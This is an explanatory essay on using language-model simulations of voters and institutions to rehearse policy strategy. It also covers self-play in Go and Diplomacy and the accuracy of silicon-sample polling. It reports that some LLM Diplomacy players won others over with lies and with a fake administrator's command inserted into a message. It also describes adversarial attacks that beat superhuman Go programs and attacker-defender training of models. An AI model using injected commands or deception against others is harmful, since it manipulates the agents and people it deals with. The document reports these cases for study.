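# Simulating human institutions with language models as a rehearsal ground for strategy

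## The idea of rehearsing strategy against simulated people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write what a person might say when given a description of that person. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used this ability to simulate survey respondents, the inhabitants of a small town, committees, and governments in a crisis. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as data that researchers could use as if it came from human subjects. Most of this work serves social science or market research. A more ambitious use would be to let someone who has to deal with voters, rivals or regulators first practice a strategy many times on simulated ones. An AI system might practice the same way. A strategy here means a plan for what to do in each situation that may arise, including how to respond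 to what others do.

The idea's appeal comes from games. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, was given only the rules and began with random moves. Through self-play, or playing against itself, it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). This kind of practice needs a simulator, meaning anything that takes a situation and an action and returns what happens next. For chess, a short list of rules is enough to simulate the game perfectly with almost no computation.

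Unlike board games, politics, markets and war don't come with a list of rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, observe that planning by search had succeeded most where a perfect simulator existed, while the dynamics of real problems are often complex and unknown. Their program, MuZero, was not given the rules and learned a model of each game by playing it, which took 20 billion frames for the Atari video games. A finance ministry usually gets only one attempt at a tax reform. France had planned to increase its carbon tax but halted the increase after the Yellow Vests protests broke out in November 2018, as the economists Douenne and Fabre recount. The government could not rerun that autumn to test whether a different announcement would have prevented the protests.

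Language models seem to offer a way around this. If a model can answer as a voter or a union leader would, software can simulate the public's response to a tax reform and rerun the simulation as often as anyone likes. The company Simile, whose founder Joon Sung Park built some of the first simulated communities as a researcher at Stanford, argues that pilots and surgeons rehearse, but decisions that affect millions of people take effect without rehearsal. According to Simile's *The Simulation Company*, clients already rehearse earnings calls, model the outcomes of lawsuits and test policy changes. Dina reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026) that the firm had raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes a similar prospect for political campaigns, which could run focus groups of hundreds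 or thousands of synthetic voters.

Intelligence agencies have also taken an interest. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) presents a project of the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel in which people play wargames alongside or against simulated personas. A wargame is an exercise in which players make the decisions of opposing sides in a conflict or crisis. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the main reason for automating such exercises, which is that software can play the same game many times and show the full range of outcomes.

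In most of these uses, a person reads the output and decides what to do. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives that decision to a language model, which acts as a planner and proposes a schedule of income tax rates. Simulated workers with written biographies then adjust how much they work over a "tax year", and the planner revises the schedule based on the results. Whether a schedule that does well in this learning loop would do well in a real country depends on how closely the simulated workers behave like real ones, and therefore on what a language model does when it plays a person.

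### How a language model imitates a person

Given a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) w₁ … wₙ, a language model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step until an answer is complete. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain why this procedure produces characters. The training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles, and a network that predicts such text well has to learn regularities in how different people talk and react. Suppose a text says that its speaker drives a van to work, and then that the price of diesel has gone up. A complaint is now a more probable continuation than applause, because van drivers in the training text complain about the price of diesel.

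A persona prompt exploits this. It is text, placed before the question, that tells the model which person to answer as. For example:

> You are a 52-year-old home-care nurse in a French village. You drive 70 kilometres a day in a diesel car and did not vote at the last election. The government has announced that diesel will cost six cents more per litre from January. Do you support the measure? Give your reason in one sentence.

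Replacing the nurse with a student in Lyon who has no car changes the probable answers. A thousand such prompts, matched to census proportions, make up a simulated electorate. Some researchers put much more into the prompt. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) summarises a project in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Whenever the model had to answer as one of them, they gave it that person's full transcript.

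Calling a simulated character a "person" can mislead, because many facts about the character aren't fixed in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object and just gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. If you ask the model to reveal the object and then regenerate its reply, it may name a different one. Similarly, the nurse's savings and her opinion of the local mayor aren't settled until some text states them, and a second run may settle them differently. This does little harm for a single survey question, and repeated runs even give a range of possible nurses. But in a simulation that covers months of imagined time, the software has to record what each character has said and done, or the characters become inconsistent.

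After the initial training on text, developers train commercial models again to be helpful assistants, and Anthis and colleagues warn that this can make simulated people unrealistically agreeable. They suggest asking the model to predict, as an outside expert, how a certain kind of person would respond, instead of telling it to be that person. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park says that much of the training text records what people said online, which often differs from what they do. A voter who tells a pollster that a tax is an outrage may still pay it without protest. Simile therefore collects data on behaviour as well as opinions.

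### A ministry rehearses a fuel tax

A finance ministry planning a fuel tax must choose the rate, the starting date, how to use the revenue, who announces the tax and what to offer the hauliers' union beforehand. It could rehearse these choices with simulated voters who answer polls and may join protests, simulated unions that decide whether to strike, and simulated legislators who amend the bill and vote on it. The ministry would make an announcement, follow the reactions for a few simulated months, then reset the simulation and try another. After thousands of runs, it would pick the plan that fared best. An AI system could test the plans and pick one, learning from each run.

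Douenne describes a French survey, made with Fabre shortly after the Yellow Vests movement, about a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to citizens. The scheme would have left 70% of households better off, but only 10% of them would have supported it. Most respondents believed that they would lose money. An official who saw these figures might well decide to send every household a leaflet with the right numbers. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) tested something close to that. Changing people's beliefs could raise support substantially, but giving them information changed their beliefs only a little, so the leaflet would probably have raised support less than the official hoped.

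### Three levels of fidelity

Whether simulated voters would have warned the ministry about the leaflet depends on the simulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the people or institution it stands for on a stated measure. Fidelity is best judged at three separate levels, because success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

1. *Present opinion.* The simulation matches what people say now. Simulated French voters give the tax about 10% support, with the right differences between town and country.
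2. *Response.* The simulation matches how people react to a new action. Simulated voters who receive the leaflet change their minds about as much as real voters would, which is to say not much.
3. *Institutional behaviour.* The simulation matches what an organised body does over many moves against an opponent. The simulated union rejects the first offer, finds allies in parliament and calls its strike at the moment that hurts the ministry most, if that is what the real union would do.

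Much of the best-known evidence concerns present opinion. Park and colleagues built agents from interviews, and these agents reproduced their subjects' answers on a standard American social survey 85% as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Stanford HAI cautions, however, that such agents are not yet reliable enough to use. More recently, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) described a study in which digital twins, simulated respondents built from data about particular individuals, did not yet replicate those individuals' views.

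Even a perfect measure of present opinion would not be enough for a strategist, because it describes opinion before anyone acts. A strategy consists of statements of the form "if we do this and they do that, we then do the other", and each one depends on a claim about how people will respond. A simulation could correctly put support for the tax at 10% and still wrongly predict that the leaflet would win over half the country, since a model trained to be agreeable may respond too favourably to a well-argued leaflet. The ministry would then spend its budget on leaflets. A simulation that wrongly put support at 20% but got the effect of each announcement right would still rank the announcements correctly. The ministry could use it to choose between announcements, but not to judge whether a bill had a majority.

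In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical essay on silicon samples (sets of simulated respondents), the statistician Ben Recht (2026) draws a related distinction between using a poll to measure something that exists now and using it to forecast something that has yet to happen. Forecasting an election does not require talking to voters, so a model may work perfectly well, but it must be tested against the election result rather than against a poll.

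Institutional behaviour is even harder to simulate, because each move changes the situation for the next one. If the simulated union accepts a compensation package that the real union would refuse, all the later practice concerns a dispute that will never take place. Park accepts that errors can build up when many agents interact, and distinguishes simulations that converge from those that diverge. Networks of people, for instance, generally form a few heavily connected hubs despite small errors. An election or the outbreak of the First World War could turn out differently on each run, so Park would run the simulation perhaps a hundred times and report how often each outcome occurs. That is sensible, but the frequencies describe the simulator, and runs that share an overly pliable union will agree with one another even if the real union would refuse.

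One recent test compared simulated people with a real group whose members were changing their minds. In 2017 South Korea convened a panel of citizens to deliberate on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and the organisers released records from the first survey. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from these records, put them through the same procedure and compared them with the real panel at each stage. The agents failed to reproduce the opinions in the first survey, even though they were built from it, and they gave too little weight to their peers' arguments. The simulation therefore got both people's existing opinions and their responses to others wrong, before it had to model any institution. Such tests are still uncommon. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that most earlier simulations were checked for plausibility or against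 controlled experiments, and seldom for whether they predicted what people did in the world.

Strategists face two more problems that pollsters can mostly ignore. A planner that searches hard for a winning plan tends to find and rely on the simulator's mistakes, which is called model exploitation. Real people may also change their behaviour once they learn of a prediction or plan about them, which is called reflexivity.

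### Leakage, and why the future makes a better test than the past

A test of the ministry's simulator is too easy if the answer, or reports of it, appeared in the model's training data. This problem is called leakage. For example, a natural test is to replay a known case by simulating France in the autumn of 2018, announcing the tax, and checking whether protests follow. They very likely will, but the training text contains years of articles about the Yellow Vests, so the result may show only that the model can reproduce what they reported.

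*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a simple example from finance. A headline from July 2020 announces a government loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. If a model "predicts" a jump in the share price, its training data probably included both the announcement and the next day's reports of the surge. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric treatment, states more generally that leakage inflates a model's measured performance when the test cases are more likely than others to have been in the training data and the model does better on such cases. Famous political crises meet both conditions especially well.

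Telling the model to forget what came later does not solve the problem. Nor does limiting it to old documents, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A web search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The choice of test question can also give the answer away. If someone asks in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100 and the answer is already known, it must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Even the official date at which a model's training data ends is unreliable. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November, then gave the correct date when a prompt told it that its cutoff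 was a month later. Paleka and colleagues concede that it may have guessed, and they regard a model's release date as the safe limit.

A cleverer repair is to look only at differences between personas. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) replays the inflation forecasts of 2021 using personas with different historical experience, and studies the gap between their forecasts. If recall of the true outcome shifts every persona's forecast by the same amount λ, subtraction removes it, because (a + λ) − (b + λ) = a − b. But the shift may differ between personas. A persona description that evokes the 1970s may lead the model to recall documents that discuss the 1970s and 2021 together, and then λ no longer cancels.

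This weak point is serious for someone comparing strategies. Suppose the ministry replays 2018 with two announcements, the one France made and a new one. Only the one France made resembles the thousands of articles about burning barricades. The simulation may well favour the new announcement for that reason alone, and the ministry would think it had found a better plan.

*DatedGPT* (2026) addresses the problem by training twelve models from scratch, each on text that stops at the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. In a test on stock returns, models whose training data covered the outcome period had an advantage of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation over what was possible without that data. A model trained only on text through 2017 could replay the fuel tax without information about how it ended. But each model has 1.3 billion parameters, which is very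 small by current standards, and may simulate a union leader poorly.

The remaining option is to test models on events that have not happened yet. Researchers can put unresolved questions to a model, wait, and then score the answers, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise ranks fresh data and forward-looking tests among the stronger safeguards. Anthis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish simulated predictions before the human data comes in, preferably next to the predictions of human experts. Our ministry could find a government abroad that has announced a fuel tax but not yet levied it, record how its simulated public reacts, and compare that with the real reaction a year later, though this would give it only one result.

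## How self-play made game programs superhuman, and what it needs

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by imitating moves from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, replaced the human games with a training loop described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero later used almost the same loop for chess and shogi.

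### The loop, step by step

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any board position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that estimates whether the player to move will win. Training starts with random weights, so both outputs are uninformative at first. The program then repeats four steps.

1. *Search.* Before each move the program runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue. At every branch, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average v of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts the earlier visits. The search therefore begins with moves that the network rates as likely, concentrates on those that turn out well, and sometimes goes back to neglected ones.
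2. *Play.* The program picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search visited it. Then it does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules give a result z of +1 or −1.
3. *Train.* The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's move probabilities, π, and v moves closer to z. Formally, it minimises (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.
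4. *Repeat.* The updated network plays both sides of the next games.

The loop works because search usually finds much better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network on the search results improves that guess, and the next search starts from the improved guess. Search still helps after training. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the finished network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

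AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and it later won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. A longer run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but played worse. Playing well is therefore a separate skill from playing like a person, and the difference matters a good deal when the other players are people.

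Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in twelve hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. For chess, that is roughly 1,360 games a second, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

### Why practice against yourself can be enough

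A program trained this way has never met a human opponent, so one might expect an unfamiliar style to throw it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a mathematical reason why it need not. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies x and y. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if players may randomise,

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V.

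A strategy that achieves the maximum on the left earns at least V on average, whatever the opponent does. If the game is balanced, V is zero and the strategy cannot lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the plan. When both players use such strategies, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that well-designed self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium in these games, which is why self-play could succeed in chess, Go and two-player poker without human data.

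The guarantee only protects against losing on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who had studied the opponent would win every round. This limitation matters little in chess and Go, because a strong program can take advantage of most mistakes without having to predict them.

### Holes in superhuman Go programs

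The theorem covers the exact equilibrium strategy, and a trained network only approximates it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that the approximation can have serious weaknesses. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by much the same loop as AlphaZero. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

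The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Extra search helped only partly. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in over 90% of games without computer help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other superhuman programs that the same attack beats.

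KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- *More practice on ring positions.* KataGo had been practising them for well over a year by May 2024. A retrained adversary still won 56% of games against it, even with 65,536 simulations per move.
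- *Repeated attack and defence.* Nine rounds produced a version of KataGo that beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of that version's computing power, won 81% of games against it when it ran 512 simulations per move.
- *A different type of network.* A Go program built on a vision transformer had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect self-play itself. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may never explore the situations it misjudges. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the defences made attacks take more computing power to find. But Go, with its perfect rules and millions of practice games, is about the most favourable setting there is. A strategist trained in a rougher simulator should expect to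 have weaknesses too, and a real rival would need to find only one.

### What the loop requires

AlphaZero's self-play loop needs exact rules both to play games and to search for moves. In each search, it uses the rules to work out the position after each sequence of moves, to tell when the game is over and to score the result. MuZero searches with a learned model instead, but it still needs the real game for practice. A ministry planning a fuel tax has no equivalent of that game to practise in.

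Self-play also needs a clear score. In Go, the outcome z is a win or a loss, and nobody disputes it. A fuel tax raises revenue, cuts emissions, angers commuters and may lose the government an election, and someone has to decide how to weigh these effects against each other before a program can learn from them. Some of the effects take years to appear.

Each game must take little time and compute, because self-play can require millions of them. AlphaZero played 44 million. The opponent also has to improve along with the learner, because a learner that always faces the same opponent can settle on whatever beats that opponent. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trained language models on two-player zero-sum games, found that training against a fixed opponent failed while self-play kept producing gains.

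Even if a simulator met all four requirements, the zero-sum guarantee would not apply to the ministry's dispute with the hauliers. A long strike hurts both sides, so both can gain from a settlement, which makes the dispute partly a problem of cooperation.

### When the other players have to cooperate

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why a program that expects perfect play gains from human mistakes when it competes with people but suffers from them when it cooperates. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst and picks a branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the human errs and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The program picks a branch worth 8 points if its partner responds correctly, but the human errs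 and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

Partners also need shared conventions, and self-play can produce strange ones. Carroll and colleagues mention programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. To study the problem, they built a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a model of human play. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while their partner was filling the bottom one. In another they kept walking round the counter in one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way.

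The researchers then trained agents to play alongside a simple imitation of human players, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. In a study with 60 people, these agents beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted. The human model had to be reasonably good, since a planning program that relied on an inaccurate one got stuck in loops and could do much worse than with an accurate one. Human data may not be the only remedy. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to work with many different conventions, and in one kitchen people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner.

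The board game Diplomacy shows the same failure on a much larger scale. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An army rarely gets far without support from another player's units, so players form alliances and later break them. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves.

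Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human data. In a two-player version, which is zero-sum, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. (It had holes as well, since a program trained only to exploit it won about 90% of the time.) In the seven-player game an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. The researchers used SearchBot, an earlier program built from human games, as a stand-in for human-like play:

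| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA easily beat a lone outsider but scored below average when it was the outsider. The last two rows are the most informative, because the two DORAs differed only in their random starting point and still could not work together. An order to support an ally's attack has to match the attack exactly, so two groups of players can each settle on a sensible way of coordinating and still fail to coordinate with each other. More training would not have fixed this, because the agent already played well by its own group's conventions.

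Some games with more than two players are free of this problem. Self-play produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. The problem gets worse the more players need allies, and people in politics usually need them a lot.

### Pulling play towards human behaviour

The Diplomacy researchers' repair was to keep self-play but penalise moves that people would not make. They first train a network on records of human games to estimate τ(a), the probability that a person would choose action a. The agent then maximises its expected score minus λ times a measure of how far its choices depart from τ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For fixed action values Q(a), the best solution is

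π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The probability of an action is its imitation probability, τ(a), multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value. A smaller λ gives value more weight relative to imitation. Suppose people choose a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and that the bold move is worth 0.2 more. With λ = 1, the agent plays the bold move 12% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1 it does so 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 practically always. If τ(a) is zero, the agent never plays the action, however valuable it looks, which rules out private conventions that no human uses.

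Bakhtin and colleagues gave their agent Diplodocus different values of λ for different purposes. While planning, the agent models the players with a range of λ values, so that some stick closely to human habits and others play more sharply. It then chooses its own move with a very low λ, so in effect it looks for a strong response to roughly human behaviour. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, had already used a pull towards human play, but such pulls had mostly served to make training more efficient, not to help a program cooperate with people.

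The test was a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. A program that had learned the best response to the imitation network averaged 23% and ranked sixth. The researchers think training had fitted this program too closely to that network's mistakes. Each program played only about 50 games, so the margins of error are wide, and the researchers do not claim that Diplodocus beats the best humans. But three expert players, who judged the games without knowing which program was which, each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to work with.

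Meta used the same approach in Cicero, which played the full game of Diplomacy, including private negotiation in English. Cicero combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planner and reached human-level play in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis which found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy and less through its messages.

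Both agents depended on a large archive of people playing the exact game the agent was learning. No comparable archive exists for a French fuel-tax dispute, because such disputes don't recur thousands of times from the same starting position. A language model could perhaps supply τ instead, by estimating what a union leader would do next, but any error in its imitation would affect what the agent learns.

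### Language models as players

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues instead gave ordinary language models a written description of the board and let them negotiate and issue orders. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 was one of the two best. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid. Changing the basic instructions to push Devstral-Small to attack raised its wins from three games in ten to nine in ten. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably play better. All the opponents were models, so the scores cannot be compared with Cicero's results against people.

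One experiment in the same study suggests a problem with training a strategist against simulated people. A model playing Turkey had to win over the other powers, all of which regarded it as an enemy. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little, while lies and sincere apologies did better. A fake administrator's command, inserted into a diplomatic message, worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. A program that practised against these opponents would learn to send such commands, which a human player would ignore or laugh at.

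Other work has trained language models by self-play instead of only testing them. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) cites studies from 2023 in which self-play improved agents at negotiation and at Werewolf, a party game of bluffing and accusation. *SPIRAL* found that the reasoning skills its models learned from games carried over to other tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026) set an attacking model against a defending one at large scale. The defender grew steadily harder to trick, but attackers often used a narrow set of methods until they trained against several defenders. *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games, which could ease the shortage of ready-made ones.

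Most of this progress has come in contests with two sides and a score that software can check, where self-play already had the best record. Full Diplomacy has more than two sides and is also expensive to play. At about 75 cents a game, the lowest price in Duffy and colleagues' test, playing as many games as AlphaZero did to learn chess would cost about $33 million.

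## Simulated survey respondents

A program that practises against simulated voters can learn only what those voters get right. Surveys are the easiest place to check them, because real people have answered the same questions. The usual starting point is a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who named the method silicon sampling. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had the language model GPT-3 predict how each had voted. The predictions matched the participants' own votes 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

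That number is less surprising than it looks. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) points out that the descriptions in this line of work include party identification and ideology, and that anyone who knows a voter is a conservative Republican can usually guess the vote. The surveys covered 2012 to 2020, so GPT-3's training data probably also included text about the earlier elections.

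### From a census table to a poll result

Simulating a survey starts with a table of the population in which each cell stands for one combination of characteristics. Verasight, an American survey company, drew 1,000 profiles per state from a table with 21 million cells. Cells that represent more people supply more profiles, so the sample resembles the population.

Software then turns each profile into a persona prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) includes one for a 47-year-old Polish woman who lives in a small town and is coping on her present income. The prompt lists 31 attributes, 21 of which describe how much she cares about things such as wealth, tradition and nature. It then asks how worried she is about climate change and tells the model to return one of five answers and nothing else.

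Most researchers put each question to the model separately, so it can't see the simulated respondent's earlier answers. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, compared this with asking GPT-5.4 for all of a simulated Singaporean's answers at once. Asking for them all at once took 3 seconds per respondent instead of 20 and cost half a cent instead of one cent, and the answers resembled those in the human survey at least as closely.

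If the mix of profiles doesn't match the population, researchers correct it by weighting. Each respondent i has an answer yᵢ and a weight wᵢ, which is the population share of the respondent's group divided by its share of the sample. The estimate is the weighted average, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. If rural drivers make up 30% of the ministry's simulated voters but 20% of real ones, each simulated rural driver gets a weight of two thirds. Weighting doesn't correct the error if the model's answers misrepresent what rural drivers think.

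Samples differ mostly in how much each profile contains. The smallest profiles have a dozen or so demographic facts. Park and colleagues used transcripts of two-hour interviews. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins that were each given one person's answers to 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. Answering the questions took each person almost two and a half hours on average.

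Other developers fine-tune the model instead of changing the prompt, which means they train it further on large collections of human answers. Peng and colleagues tried to build their twins on one such model, Centaur, and found its performance unsatisfactory, though they suspect that the underlying Llama model or their own formatting may have been the cause.

### What counts as a match

Researchers score these samples in four main ways:

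- *Individual accuracy* compares each simulated answer with the answer of the real person behind the profile.
- *Answer distributions* compare, question by question, the share of people who choose each option. A sample can do well here while getting most individuals wrong, as long as the errors cancel.
- *Correlations between answers* show whether the same opinions go together in the simulated population as in the real one.
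- *Coverage of respondents* checks whether each real person has a simulated counterpart with a similar full set of answers.

The last two matter to the ministry. Suppose half the country strongly opposes the fuel tax and half would be willing to block a road. If these are the same people, half the country may be ready to block roads over the tax. If the two attitudes are unrelated, the share is only a quarter. Simulations of these two cases would produce the same poll results.

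### What "85% as accurate" means

The 85% score for Park and colleagues' interview agents is the agents' accuracy divided by people's accuracy in repeating their own answers, so the agents got fewer than 85% of the answers right. Peng and colleagues cite a similar result for an earlier test of digital twins, which scored 72%. People scored about 82% when repeating their own answers, so the twins' relative accuracy was 88% (0.72/0.82).

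Such a ratio is hard to judge without knowing what a poor method would score, a comparison that Peng and colleagues supplied. They ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans and their digital twins, with 164 preregistered outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Many of the studies were new, so the model could not have read their results. They defined accuracy as 1 − (average distance between the twin's and the person's answers)/(length of the scale). On a scale from 0 to 10, missing by 2.5 points on average gives 75%.

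The twins scored 74.8%, and random answers scored 62.9%. Dividing the random score by the 82% that people score against their own answers gives a "relative accuracy" of about 77%, though this figure is rough because the 82% comes from different questions. Twins given only 14 demographic facts did not do significantly worse than twins given the full 500 answers.

The detailed profiles did help distinguish people from one another. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues computed the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers. The average was 0.197, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. That is low, but higher than the demographic profiles achieved. In one study, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. A conventional machine-learning model would have needed real answers from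 about 180 participants in the study itself to match the twins' average correlation. Park and colleagues reported a higher correlation, but they computed it across the questions each person answered. That is an easier test because an agent can raise its score by giving answers that are popular with everyone.

A ministry mostly wants averages, and the extra detail did not make those more accurate. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. The mean of a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, and 0.352² is 0.12, so the twins came about as close as a poll of eight to ten people would. Adding more twins does not help much, because the error comes from the model. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Peng and colleagues'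 twins also did worse on political questions than on social or personality ones.

### Polls and an election

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published its own test of digital twins in September 2026. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Suchecki and Florès note that Pew found similar match rates whether the models' reasoning was set to low, medium or high.

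Verasight simulated voters in 14 competitive US Senate races with a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 and froze the forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 election. The model could not have memorized the results, because they did not exist yet. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated ones doing badly, but other researchers can check the forecasts against the vote.

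| | Simulated voters | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the error was a lean shared across races. The mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so removing the lean leaves about 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls, a modest difference with only 14 races. However, Verasight had calibrated its population table to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party identification, so part of the forecast's accuracy may come from the table rather than from the language model's information about voters.

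Elections are also a favourable subject for simulation, because the training text contains many polls about them. In Verasight's test of the THESEUS system, simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A ministry rehearsing a new tax would mostly ask questions like these.

### Why groups can look too different or too similar

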